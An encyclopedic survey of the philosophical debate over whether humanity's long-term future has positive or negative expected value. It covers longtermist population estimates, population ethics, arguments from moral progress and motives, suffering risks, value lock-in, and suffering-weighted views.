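# Whether the expected value of humanity's long-term future is positive or negative

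## What the question asks and what an answer depends on

Whether the expected value of humanity's long-term future is positive or negative is an open question in ethics and decision theory. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A positive sum means the future is better than nothing in expectation, and a negative sum means it is worse. Much of the value at issue is welfare, or how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. The welfare of animals counts too, as would that of conscious digital minds if anyone built them.

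Philosophers took up the question because a common argument for reducing extinction risk depends on the answer. Longtermism is usually formulated as the view that today's actions differ in value mainly through their effects on the very long-term future. Many longtermists also argue that extinction-risk reduction, meaning action that lowers the probability that humanity dies out, should be a global priority. They count the years or lives that extinction would prevent, and they take those lives to be good on average. The best-known versions of the argument discuss the numbers at length but include only a few sentences on whether the lives would be good.

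### The premise behind the large numbers

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supplied the classic calculation. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Computers drawing on one star's output could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and a typical estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁷ or less. Stars times operations, divided by what one brain needs, leaves room for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's lower figure of ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in all. Every second of delay in settling space forfeits potential lives, but never settling it forfeits far more. So Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that would annihilate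 Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.)

All this assumes that the lives would be worth having. Bostrom acknowledges this and calls it "a weak assumption", because people commonly suppose that even present human lives are worthwhile, and because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a life worth living. But a civilisation able to provide those conditions may not do so. Andreas Mogensen (2023) raises the same objection to later writers in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Derek Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Toby Ord described his hopeful picture as one of potential, not prophecy. A pessimist can accept what they say about humanity's potential and still expect humanity to fail to realise it.

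Greaves and MacAskill are more open about the premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper from September 2019. For the sake of exposition, they assume the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so that adding a good life makes the world better. They put the expected number of future people at 10¹⁵ or more, and quote a later calculation by Bostrom that uses 10¹⁶ lives, on which reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. They state that the argument requires future people to have positive welfare on average, and they concede that its conclusion is fragile. It weakens or disappears on "person-affecting" views, which give little or no weight to creating happy people for its own sake, and becomes unclear if negative welfare weighs more than positive. Even someone who holds the total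 view could reasonably doubt that average future welfare will be above zero.

They also cite Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2013 that what matters most is the general trajectory of our descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. That thesis does not require the future to be good, since turning a terrible future around would matter just as much. The further step from "the long-term future matters most" to "so make sure there is one" depends on the premise that the future's expected value is positive.

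The population figures in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 revision of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, taken from estimates by Toby Newberry, show most clearly how much depends on that step.

| How far civilisation spreads | Future lives, no digital minds | Future lives, with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

A 0.01% probability that biological humans settle the Milky Way at full capacity contributes 10³² lives to the expected total, 10¹⁸ times as many as the Earth-only scenario would contribute if it were certain. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario to which one gives any credence tends to determine the estimate, and how one spreads the remaining credence over smaller futures makes very little difference.

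If lives in a settled galaxy were on average slightly worse than nothing, the same 10³² would make survival an enormous loss. Most of the future's expected value or disvalue therefore lies in futures with space settlement, and conditions on Earth over the next few centuries matter to the total mainly as evidence of how those futures would go. This reasoning gives full weight to small probabilities of enormous populations. Greaves and MacAskill consider that assumption controversial and think their case may depend on it.

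Some recent work leaves out futures of negative value. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, in which he includes human extinction and a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. *Beyond Existential Risk* critically examines the arguments for "Dichotomy", the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific very high value. If Dichotomy is true, the sign of the expected value is hardly in question, because a future far below zero has almost no probability.

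### How the Global Priorities Institute posed it

The Global Priorities Institute was a research institute at the University of Oxford where mainly philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. In October 2020, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues devoted a section of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* to "The value of the future of humanity". They point out that longtermists who make extinction risk a priority are assuming that humanity's survival has positive expected value. Under some conceivable scenarios, and some ways of judging social welfare, we should instead expect the bad in the future to outweigh the good. They therefore want researchers to consider whether the expected value is positive or negative, and how large it is, before comparing ways of preventing extinction.

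They mainly ask what the expected value is, allowing that it might be negative "or just unclear", and how the answer changes under utilitarianism, under other theories of value, and under uncertainty about which theory is right. They also ask whether longtermists should worry more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about securing the best. This could be justified if the worst outcomes are worse than the best are good, if fewer people are working to prevent them, or if bad outcomes simply deserve more weight.

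Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Greaves and colleagues ask economists for the sign and size of an analogous "value of a statistical civilisation", which can serve as a price on premature human extinction. A negative price would mean that extinction was a benefit. They also ask which kinds of lives neither raise nor lower social welfare, and whether option value (the value of leaving the choice to better-informed people later) is a strong reason to prevent extinction even for those unsure of the sign.

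In 2020, the only literature to cite on the main question, whether the expected value of humanity's long-term future might be negative or unclear, was two informal essays. The work on option value was an unpublished manuscript by MacAskill.

The February 2019 edition, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues' *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), had a blunter heading, "Sign of the value of the continued existence of humanity", and nearly the same list without the statistical civilisation. By November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) had dropped the separate section from its philosophy agenda and spread the topics across other sections. The neutral level for a life, now explicitly including non-human lives, and the asymmetry between good and bad are under welfare. Deference to future agents is under considerations other than welfare, and extinction risk and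 large-scale future suffering each have their own entry. The agenda also includes a question that is new in this form, whether there are strong reasons to prefer humanity's survival to its succession by non-human life or digital minds. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, according to its history page, but the agendas remain online.

### Where zero lies and how lives add up

A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero, but people who agree on the facts can disagree about where zero is. Mogensen gives the example of broiler chickens. Some writers think these birds have the most wretched lives of any farm animal. F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk reviewed their conditions, including ample food and water and a pre-slaughter death rate of about 5%, and judged that their lives were short and dull but not bad overall. If a future contains very many lives with welfare near zero,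 a small change in where zero is set can change whether its total welfare is positive or negative.

A second zero is the welfare level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. On the total view, the two zeros are the same. Critical-level views set the second one higher, at some positive level *c*, and add up each person's welfare minus *c*. Ten billion contented people, each with a welfare of 5, are worth +50 billion on the total view. With a critical level of 8, each counts for −3, and the total is −30 billion. Philosophers adopt such views to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a population of excellent ones. The drawback, Mogensen argues, is that most animal lives probably count as negative, even if the animals are glad to be alive.

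Average views can turn a negative answer positive. They divide total welfare by the number of beings, so the value of an extra life depends on everyone else's welfare. Wild animals make up most of the beings with moral standing that have lived on Earth, and there is some reason to fear that their average welfare has been negative. If the average so far is −5, new lives at −1 would raise it, so a future full of mildly bad lives would count as an improvement. Most specialists in population ethics regard this as a strong objection to average views.

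Another rival is the procreation asymmetry: adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Critics have often said that this favours extinction, since any future will include some miserable people and the happy ones cannot make up for them. Mogensen shows that this inference fails. If a world contains one person at welfare 5, adding two people at 1 each does not make it worse, because both lives are good. Changing the newcomers' welfare to −1 and 5 then seems an improvement, since the gain of 4 outweighs the loss of 2. If the one-person world were better than this last world, it would also be better than the world with two newcomers at 1, which the asymmetry rules out. So adding a bad life and a good life together need not make things worse. The same reasoning gives optimists little support, though, because on this view additional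 good lives can cancel out improvements as well as harms.

Someone unsure which theory is right will probably be less optimistic than someone who is sure of the total view, because several respectable theories give bad lives more weight than good ones. Mogensen knows of nobody who treats promoting happiness as fundamentally more important than relieving suffering.

### Probably good, good in expectation, good to preserve

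The expected value of the future can be negative even if a good future is more likely than a bad one. Suppose the future has a 50% chance of being worth +10, a 40% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth −40. The expected value is 5 + 0 − 4 = +1. If the worst outcome is worth −60 instead and the probabilities stay the same, the expected value is 5 + 0 − 6 = −1.

In both versions, a good future is five times as likely as a bad one and there is a 90% chance of avoiding a bad one, so things will probably turn out all right. But whether the expected value is positive or negative in each version depends entirely on how bad the bad future is. Evidence that most scenarios are pleasant therefore cannot show whether the expected value is positive or negative without some estimate of how likely and how bad the worst scenarios are.

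Judging the future by its expected value also involves an attitude to risk. Lara Buchak's alternative, which Mogensen discusses, allows a cautious agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the first version of the example, which has an expected value of +1, is instead valued at −40 + (0.81 × 40) + (0.25 × 10) = −5.1. Buchak holds that decisions affecting mainly future people require a very cautious attitude to risk, and Richard Pettigrew has argued that on a refined version of this principle, people who care only about the value of outcomes should prefer extinction. Mogensen rejects the claim that we must be so cautious on future people's behalf, but also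 finds that orthodox decision theory supports plain expected value less than people who use it tend to assume.

Whether preventing extinction is good is a further question, because it depends on a comparison. Mogensen compares two histories with the same past, one in which humans die out by some date and one in which they do not. Human successors, even emulated minds running on computers, may count as human here, depending on what one thinks is worth preserving. The comparison includes every being with moral standing in either history, and a history without humans may still contain such beings. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would probably leave most animals alive.

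If an action lowers the probability of extinction and changes nothing else, its expected value is the reduction in probability multiplied by the expected value with humans minus the expected value without them. In the version of the example where the future with humans is worth +1, if wildlife left to itself would be worth +3, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point has an expected value of 0.01 × (1 − 3) = −0.02, even though the human future is good in expectation. In the other version, the future with humans is worth −1. If a world without them would be worth −4, the same action has an expected value of +0.03, so preventing extinction is good even though the future it preserves is bad in expectation.

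## Arguments for a good future: moral progress and good intentions

People who think the future's expected value is positive mostly give one of two arguments. Some argue that because human lives have been getting better and moral concern has been widening, both trends will probably continue. Others argue that future agents will have enormous power, and that far more of them will want to do good than will want to do harm for its own sake.

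### Progress, and for whom

The evidence that human life has improved is strong on most measures. The online *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism, collect much of it. In the early nineteenth century, about 43% of children died before the age of five. Roughly 84% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with less than 10% by 2016. Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three-quarters of humanity lived in slavery, serfdom or some other bondage at the end of the eighteenth century. Today, about 0.5% of people are in forced labour or forced marriage.

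Whether violence has declined over history is more contested. Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that it has. But Bear Braumoeller, who studied war, saw no evidence that the mechanism by which wars escalate had changed, and thought a war deadlier than the two world wars could well happen within his readers' lifetimes.

Whether the future is good or bad depends on welfare, and measured happiness has risen much less than wealth. In their 2018 article *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that subjective well-being has recently stayed flat or improved very little, while mental health problems have become more common. They still think the average human life is worth living. When researchers in the United States sampled people's feelings during the day, happiness averaged 65 out of 100, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of American deaths. Neither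 figure is conclusive, since people may overstate their happiness, and someone with a miserable life may stay alive for the sake of their children.

The flat trend weakens the extrapolation more than it weakens the claim about the present. If people became much richer without becoming much happier, even enormous wealth might not make future people much happier. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that humanity will spend more on mental health as it solves its more basic problems, and that genetic design or virtual reality could raise welfare directly. They may be right, but this is a prediction about new technology, and the past trend gives it little support.

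The other half of the argument is Peter Singer's claim that the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, has expanded from the tribe to all of humanity. The obvious objection is factory farming. People slaughter 79 billion vertebrate land animals a year, by MacAskill's count, which appears in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022). Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, judge that the average life there is probably worse than no life at all, and note that meat consumption per head has grown for more than fifty years. Over the same period, most people came to express concern for farm animals. A forecaster in 1920 who foresaw a century of moral progress and concluded that humans would cause less suffering would have been badly wrong.

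Optimists can answer that factory farming is temporary. Plant-based and lab-grown meat will probably become cheaper than raising animals, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or stop. But even if it does, factory farming shows that technology can create a new class of victims faster than moral concern expands to include them. Conscious digital minds, if anyone builds them, would look even less like us than chickens do. Longtermists haven't been especially quick to extend their moral concern either. Browning and Veit (2025) complain that longtermist work has been almost exclusively about humans, and that *What We Owe the Future* gives the long-term future of animals a single subsection of one chapter.

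### Today's world, spread through space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to calculate total welfare in a future where humanity as we know it settles other planets and takes its animals along. They consider human lives good on average, farmed animals' lives probably bad, and the value of wild animals' lives very uncertain but potentially negative, since most wild animals belong to small species whose young mostly die soon after birth. They weight each being's welfare by a proxy for how conscious it is. The total is positive if the proxy is the number of neurons, but negative if it is the square root of that number.

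A human has about 80 billion neurons and a beetle about 50,000, a ratio of 1.6 million to one. The square root of that ratio is about 1,265. Suppose that each human has a welfare of +1, each beetle has a welfare of −1 before weighting, and there are 100,000 beetles for every human.

| Weight | Beetles that count as much as one human | Combined weight of 100,000 beetles | Total welfare per human |
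|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,600,000 | 0.06 | +0.94 |
| Square root of that number | 1,265 | 79 | −78 |

The lives are the same in both rows. Taking the square root narrows the gap between large and small brains, so the number of beetles starts to matter. There is no agreed reason to prefer either row. A bigger brain may well make an animal cleverer, but it doesn't necessarily make its pain proportionally worse.

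Weighting animals by neuron count favours humans, but the total could still be negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every living human. Even at the lower figure, if each had as many neurons as a beetle, they would together outweigh humanity about sixty to one. By MacAskill's figures, wild fish also have 17 times as many neurons in total as humans. A positive total therefore depends heavily on there being far fewer wild animals per human in space than on Earth, or on their lives being less bad than pessimists fear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of wild animals to humans to fall, because wild populations have been shrinking. But they list the future ratio of insects to humans among the model's low-confidence assumptions, along with the moral weight and welfare of insects and the chance that humanity eventually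 improves wild animals' lives. Changing any of these could flip the sign of the total again.

Settlers might also bring no wildlife, in which case most of the negative term disappears on either weighting. The model leaves out digital minds too, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that a civilisation able to cross interstellar space would probably be very different from ours. Their conclusion that the sign of the extrapolated future is unclear seems right.

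### From poor forecasts to even odds

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) objects to extrapolation more generally. It accepts that welfare and morality have been improving but argues that this tells us little about the distant future. Granger and Jeon found forecasting even thirty years ahead extremely difficult, because trends break. In a twenty-year study of experts' political and economic predictions, Philip Tetlock found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The best-known estimates of the future's value, by contrast, assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Karl Popper also argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict, since predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it.

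The paper distinguishes weak axiological cluelessness, which is ignorance serious enough that expected-value calculations should allow for it, from strong axiological cluelessness, which is total ignorance about the long-term future's value. If our ignorance is total, the paper argues, we have no reason to think good futures more likely than bad ones, so we should treat the possible values as spread symmetrically around zero, which makes the expected value zero.

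If that is right, the only lives that count in favour of preventing extinction are those of people alive now. The paper applies this to a model of biosecurity spending by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which an extinction-level catastrophe would eliminate 10¹⁶ years of life. Counting only people alive now reduces the loss to 4 × 10¹¹ years, or fifty years for each of eight billion people. The spending is then less cost-effective, on all but one of the model's estimates, than the top charities of the evaluator GiveWell, which save a year of life for about $100.

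But this result is extremely sensitive to small changes in probability. If the probability that the future years would be mostly good rises from 50% to 50.1%, biosecurity beats those charities on four of the six estimates. The calculation assumes that good and bad futures are equal in magnitude, so a probability of 49.9% would make preventing extinction a terrible mistake. With 10¹⁶ years at stake, the strong form matters in practice only if the balance is almost perfect, and there are several reasons to doubt that ignorance gives us such a balance.

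One reply is that bad forecasts don't show that we have no information about the future. Tetlock's experts failed to predict particular political and economic developments. Whether powerful beings will generally try to avoid their own misery is a much broader question, and given the 50.1% threshold, even very weak evidence about it would matter.

The paper's main defence of equal probabilities is that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its counterpart. Optimists deny this. We give a coin even odds because we know that nothing in its shape favours heads. Nobody knows that about civilisations, and there is at least one visible difference between good and bad futures, which is that beings usually try to leave bad states but not good ones. The paper considers the objection that human biology makes lives of abject suffering rare. It replies that wild animals probably suffer more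 than they enjoy, that natural selection can favour unpleasant experiences, and that risks of astronomical suffering may be greater than we expect. These are fair points, but they are reasons to expect a *bad* future, so anyone persuaded by them is not totally ignorant about which is more likely.

Ignorance about the future also gives us no basis for choosing which welfare level the distribution should be symmetric around. On the critical-level views described earlier, the future's expected value is negative if the distribution is centred on zero welfare, but zero if it is centred on the critical level.

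Someone with no idea of the odds might do better not to assign a precise probability. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, argues that we lack a principled way of assigning one to the future being good. If the reasonable range is 40% to 60%, for example, the expected value is indeterminate rather than zero. A small piece of good news would raise an estimate of exactly 50% enough to favour survival, but the range would still include 50% after a similar shift. The evidence about forecasting supports the weak form of the argument well but does not establish the strong form.

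### What powerful agents will want

An argument from motives requires less forecasting because it does not depend on any particular trend. AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which distinguishes two ways the future might go well. In one, self-interested people bargain and build a world that is good for them to live in. In the other, altruists gain influence and use it to create value deliberately. Christiano puts more weight on the altruists, because self-interested people have little reason to create as many happy beings as they could.

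Christiano argues that altruists could keep their influence despite competition, because competition selects for patience. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want from it, has a reason to survive and gather resources now, much as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. Over a long enough period, people's preferences about the distant future should therefore prevail over their preferences about next year. Christiano expects these long-range preferences to closely resemble the moral views people profess today and to be only modestly worse than his own.

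Brauner and Grosse-Holz generalise the argument by comparing what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection. These preferences could be parallel, so that future agents value what we would. They could be orthogonal, so that future agents care about things we find neutral and are indifferent to what we care about. Or they could be opposed, so that future agents value exactly what we disvalue. Exact opposition would be a strange coincidence, because there are so many possible things to want. Even the paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with alien goals, has no particular dislike of flourishing life.

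Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise that indifferent agents can still do a great deal of harm. Future agents may create vast numbers of "sentient tools", such as digital workers, and not care how these tools feel. They reply that minds designed to be happy would contain far more welfare per unit of resources than minds designed for work would contain suffering. Suppose that indifferent agents control 99% of resources and accidentally produce −1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, while altruists control the other 1%. The altruists outweigh everyone else if they produce more than 99 units of welfare per unit of resources. With 100 units of resources in total, overall welfare is +901 if the altruists produce 1,000 units of welfare from their share and −79 if they produce 20.

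Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument works even if most futures are not good, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. They think this is true on the majority, though "not overwhelming majority", of views on which welfare is what matters.

The ninth chapter of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* applies the same asymmetry to the best and worst possible futures. Persson and Savulescu (2024) quote the main steps of the argument in *On the prospects of longtermism*. MacAskill argues that people sometimes produce good things simply because they are good, but rarely produce bad things simply because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities were typically a means to some other goal or a side effect of pursuing it. He infers that the best possible future, "eutopia", is much more likely than the worst, "anti-eutopia", and that this gives some reason to think the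 expected value of the future is positive. But he also holds that anti-eutopia would be much worse than eutopia would be good, because the worst experiences are much more intense than the best. If anti-eutopia were a hundred times as bad as eutopia is good, eutopia would have to be more than a hundred times as likely for the combined expected value of these two outcomes to be positive.

Persson and Savulescu accept the claim about motives but reject the inference. They point out that both extremes may be very improbable, and that a bad future may be the most likely of the less extreme ones.

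### Harm without malice

Their main objection is that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill many people today, but almost nobody acting alone could save as many. A living body or an ecosystem depends on many parts working together, so damage to one can ruin the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often hurt strangers for gains smaller than the harm, or hurt them by mistake. This could lead to a hellish future without anyone wanting it.

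The ease of destroying things is a good reply to the claim that very bad futures are unlikely because nobody aims at them. It is a weaker reason to expect the future's total value to be far below zero. Most of what is easy to destroy is valuable, so destroying it lowers the total towards zero. Nuclear war would cause terrible suffering, but if it ended civilisation, there would be no enormous population left to suffer for millions of years. For the total to be far below zero, something has to keep huge numbers of beings alive in bad conditions, which takes organisation.

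Factory farming shows that organised, lasting harm can happen without malice. Whether such harm is typical depends on whether the most efficient way to get what people want usually involves suffering. *An argument for why the future may be good* contends that it usually doesn't. It argues that people are lazy but seldom evil, and tolerate suffering when doing so saves them effort. But the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to need suffering, and reducing it will keep getting cheaper. This argument is plausible for meat, since growing a whole animal to eat part of it is wasteful. Nobody knows whether it holds for digital workers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure for reasons that would not apply to designed minds, but they allow that suffering might be useful for some tasks. They expect that even slight concern for such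 minds would prevent most of the harm, because giving up a little productivity would greatly improve their welfare.

Another objection is that value is hard to produce on purpose. Many longtermists think a really good life needs knowledge, freedom and friendship, for example, as well as pleasure. On this view, a world of nothing but mindless pleasure might be only mildly good, whereas a world of nothing but intense pain would be very bad. If so, altruists have to get many things right, and a future that gets only some of them right could contain a lot of suffering and little of what makes life really good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the same series as MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures*, compares a mostly great future to a small, distant island. To reach it deliberately, people would have to converge on a sufficiently accurate view of what is good and be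 motivated to pursue it. Those who think happiness alone is valuable can largely ignore this objection, but they have to accept that a world of mindless pleasure is as good as any other with the same amount of happiness.

The conclusion also depends on how far altruism outweighs malice. In a rough estimate of whether humanity would relieve more suffering in the universe than it created, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on aims parallel to ours as on opposed ones. If the ratio were 10 to 1 and everything else stayed the same, the answer would reverse. They might defend the higher figure by saying that future agents will have more knowledge and more time to reflect. But agents wiser than us could still make a future that is bad overall. Evolution biases surviving creatures towards thinking life worth living, and sincere altruists who shared that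 bias might spread life that contained more suffering than happiness.

### Which values spread

Christiano's argument also assumes that patient people will mostly have decent values. Crawford objects that fanatics can be patient too. To see what follows, Crawford uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average. If the only groups are well-meaning longtermists and people who care about the short term, and the longtermists' values always spread faster, the longtermists' share approaches 100%.

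Crawford then adds fanatics. The longtermists start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The fanatics' share rises throughout. The longtermists' share rises to just over 20% and then declines, because the growing number of fanatics pushes the average rate above 1.5.

The rates are made up, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But it is equally implausible that well-meaning longtermists will always outgrow every fanatical group, and Nazism and Maoism spread very quickly in bad times. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power by force, while conscientious people may hesitate because they worry about being wrong. Fanatics might then lock in their values before anyone outgrew them. The model therefore undermines Christiano's inference from patience to decency,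 but it does not settle which values will win.

The longest extrapolation in the argument from intentions is from people today to their distant successors. Human kindness depends on a particular evolved brain. If people learn to edit their own minds, each generation will choose its changes with a mind that the previous one altered, and small side effects could accumulate. For example, a population that made itself less anxious might also become more impulsive, and so choose its next changes less carefully. Christiano thinks technology could instead help preserve values, since people who can design their successors can pass on their values more faithfully than parents do now.

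Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that values may drift, and that those of digital minds might drift especially fast. They expect random drift to end in indifference much more often than in malice, because it is unlikely to produce values exactly opposed to altruism. Drift toward indifference would make a future run by sadists unlikely, but it would also remove the altruists whose efforts were supposed to outweigh the side effects of everyone else's actions. Whether the future's value is positive or negative would then depend on how the beings that indifferent agents create and use feel.

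## Suffering risks, lock-in and the weight of suffering

Pessimists can reach a negative answer in two ways. They can predict that the future will contain vast suffering, perhaps enough to outweigh its happiness. Or they can hold that suffering counts for more than happiness, so that even a mostly happy future could be worse than no future at all. Someone can accept the empirical prediction without the moral claim, or the reverse.

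### How a future could contain vast suffering

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Factory farming doesn't qualify because, as *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) explains, an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) notes that a future with many good lives alongside the terrible ones does qualify. So an s-risk could come true in a future whose total welfare is positive.

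Many of Baumann's examples involve sentient beings that are created for a purpose and then neglected. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that artificial minds might also learn more efficiently with negative rewards, and sufficiently complex learners might suffer from them. An advanced AI system might simulate huge numbers of people to study human psychology or predict what a rival will do. People might also fill violent games with sentient characters.

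How badly such beings fare depends largely on whether they can protect themselves. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, gives reasons on both sides. If suffering turns out not to be useful, builders could leave it out of minds meant for unpleasant work. But beings that others create and control may have nothing to bargain with, so they might never share in the general benefits of cooperation. Mogensen discusses Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy of emulated human minds that makes heavy use of "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do one task and so would probably be unable to organise for better treatment.

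Wild animals could suffer on a similar scale if settlers took ecosystems to other planets or simulated them. Even a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants create wild populations equivalent to those of a million Earths would add, in expectation, one Earth's worth of wild animals.

For anyone who thinks that suffering dominates wild animals' lives, this seems to show that human survival is bad for wild animals. If humans died out, one Earth's worth of wildlife would remain. If they survived and somehow ended all wild suffering on Earth, the expected suffering of wildlife in space would still replace it. If they did anything less, wild animals would be expected to suffer more than if humans had died out.

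The multiplication is right, but the conclusion also depends on the new ecosystems lasting as long as Earth's and being about as unpleasant, and on the probability being roughly right. Nobody has any data on that probability. If it were a tenth as high, the expected addition would be 0.1 Earths, and humans would only have to cut wild suffering on Earth by more than 10% for survival to reduce expected wild suffering overall.

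The wildlife on one extra Earth would not decide the value of the whole future either. Even with 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, each living for a year, it would add 10²⁸ insect lives over a billion years. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with people adds 10³² expected lives, or 10,000 people for every insect. On the total view, wildlife could make the sum negative only if there were far more of it than estimated here, or if the people's lives were close to neutral. Someone who gives priority to suffering could reach a negative answer much more easily.

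Deliberate harm is probably rarer than harm from indifference, but an agent that wants suffering can produce much more of it than one that merely ignores it. According to the argument from intentions, values exactly opposed to ours would be a strange coincidence. Threats are an exception, because the person making a threat chooses whatever the victim most wants to avoid. Even an agent that doesn't care about suffering might find it effective to threaten to torture millions of simulated people unless a compassionate civilisation hands over some of its resources.

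Anthis points out that threats may rarely have to be carried out to work, and that potential victims could commit in advance to ignoring them. Both are good points, but the second can weaken the first. If the victim has promised never to give in and the threatener has promised to follow through, the threatener will carry out the torture.

People can inflict suffering out of cruelty, without any strategic reason. Baumann mentions sadism, hatred of other groups and the desire for vengeance as motives, and hopes that sadism at least will be rare. But war tends to strengthen all three, and a single malevolent person with enough power can do enormous damage, as Hitler and Stalin did. Technology could also remove a limit on that damage. Knutsson argues that the ability to create vast numbers of new beings is a basic risk factor, since without it even the most cruel ruler can only torment those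 who already exist.

Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are. Baumann describes his examples as informed guesses and thinks they might be few compared with the s-risks nobody has thought of yet. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that works on s-risks, argues that the chance of at least one s-risk may be considerable even if each scenario is very unlikely. For example, twenty independent scenarios at 0.5% each would give a combined chance of about 9.5%. The real scenarios are not independent, however, because many of them require conscious digital minds and none of those could happen if such minds are impossible.

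### States that last

A terrible situation does far more harm if nobody can end it. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. Anthis lists advanced AI, longer human lifespans and high-speed settlement of space among its possible causes. Dictators have always died, and their deaths have often given their subjects a chance of something better. A ruler who could extend life indefinitely, or run as a digital mind, would remove that chance. AI systems could enforce a regime's rules long after everyone who wrote them had died. Settlers travelling close to the speed of light could carry their values beyond the reach of anyone who later wanted to change them.

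A society could lock in bad values without a tyrant. If the governments of 1750 had been able to make their values permanent, they would have made slavery permanent, and many of the people responsible would have thought themselves decent. A society that locked in today's values might permanently enslave digital minds. The argument from moral progress therefore depends on progress continuing for long enough before values become fixed.

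But the same mechanisms could preserve a good state. An AI system that could enforce a dictator's wishes for a million years could also enforce a ban on torture. Suppose good and bad regimes are equally common, and a century is worth +1 under a good regime and −1 under a bad one. If they alternate for 10,000 centuries, the total is about zero. If one of them becomes permanent at the start, the total is about +10,000 or −10,000, but the expected value is still zero if each is equally likely to become permanent. If the bad regime has a 60% chance of becoming permanent, the expected value is −2,000.

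Lock-in raises the stakes, but it doesn't settle whether the future's expected value is positive or negative. Fanatics are more willing to seize power, which is some reason to worry that bad values are more likely to be locked in. On the other hand, people whom a regime makes miserable have a reason to overthrow it before it becomes permanent, though this offers little protection if the victims are digital workers who cannot rebel.

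### Happiness and agony on one scale

Suppose that in a future that goes fairly well, one person in a hundred lives in agony, at a welfare of −100, and everyone else has a good life at +10. Average welfare is 9.9 − 1 = +8.9, so this future is very good on the total view. If it has 10³² people, 10³⁰ of them live in agony. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the average becomes 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and the same future is worse than one with no people.

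Some suffering-focused views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering. One argument for them is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. It can be illustrated with two imaginary worlds. In the first, ten billion people are wonderfully happy, each at +100, and nobody suffers, so total welfare is one trillion. In the second, 100 billion people live in pure agony at −100, and 12 trillion others have lives barely worth living at +1. The agony comes to −10 trillion and the barely good lives to +12 trillion, so the total is two trillion, and the second world is better on the total view.

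Many people find that impossible to believe. Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a world with 102 trillion barely good lives would again count as better. Replacing happiness with knowledge, beauty or virtue doesn't help either, if enough of these can still outweigh any agony. The Center for Reducing Suffering, replying to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, offers a similar case, "Torture for Micro Pleasures", against the idea that enough tiny pleasures could justify torture.

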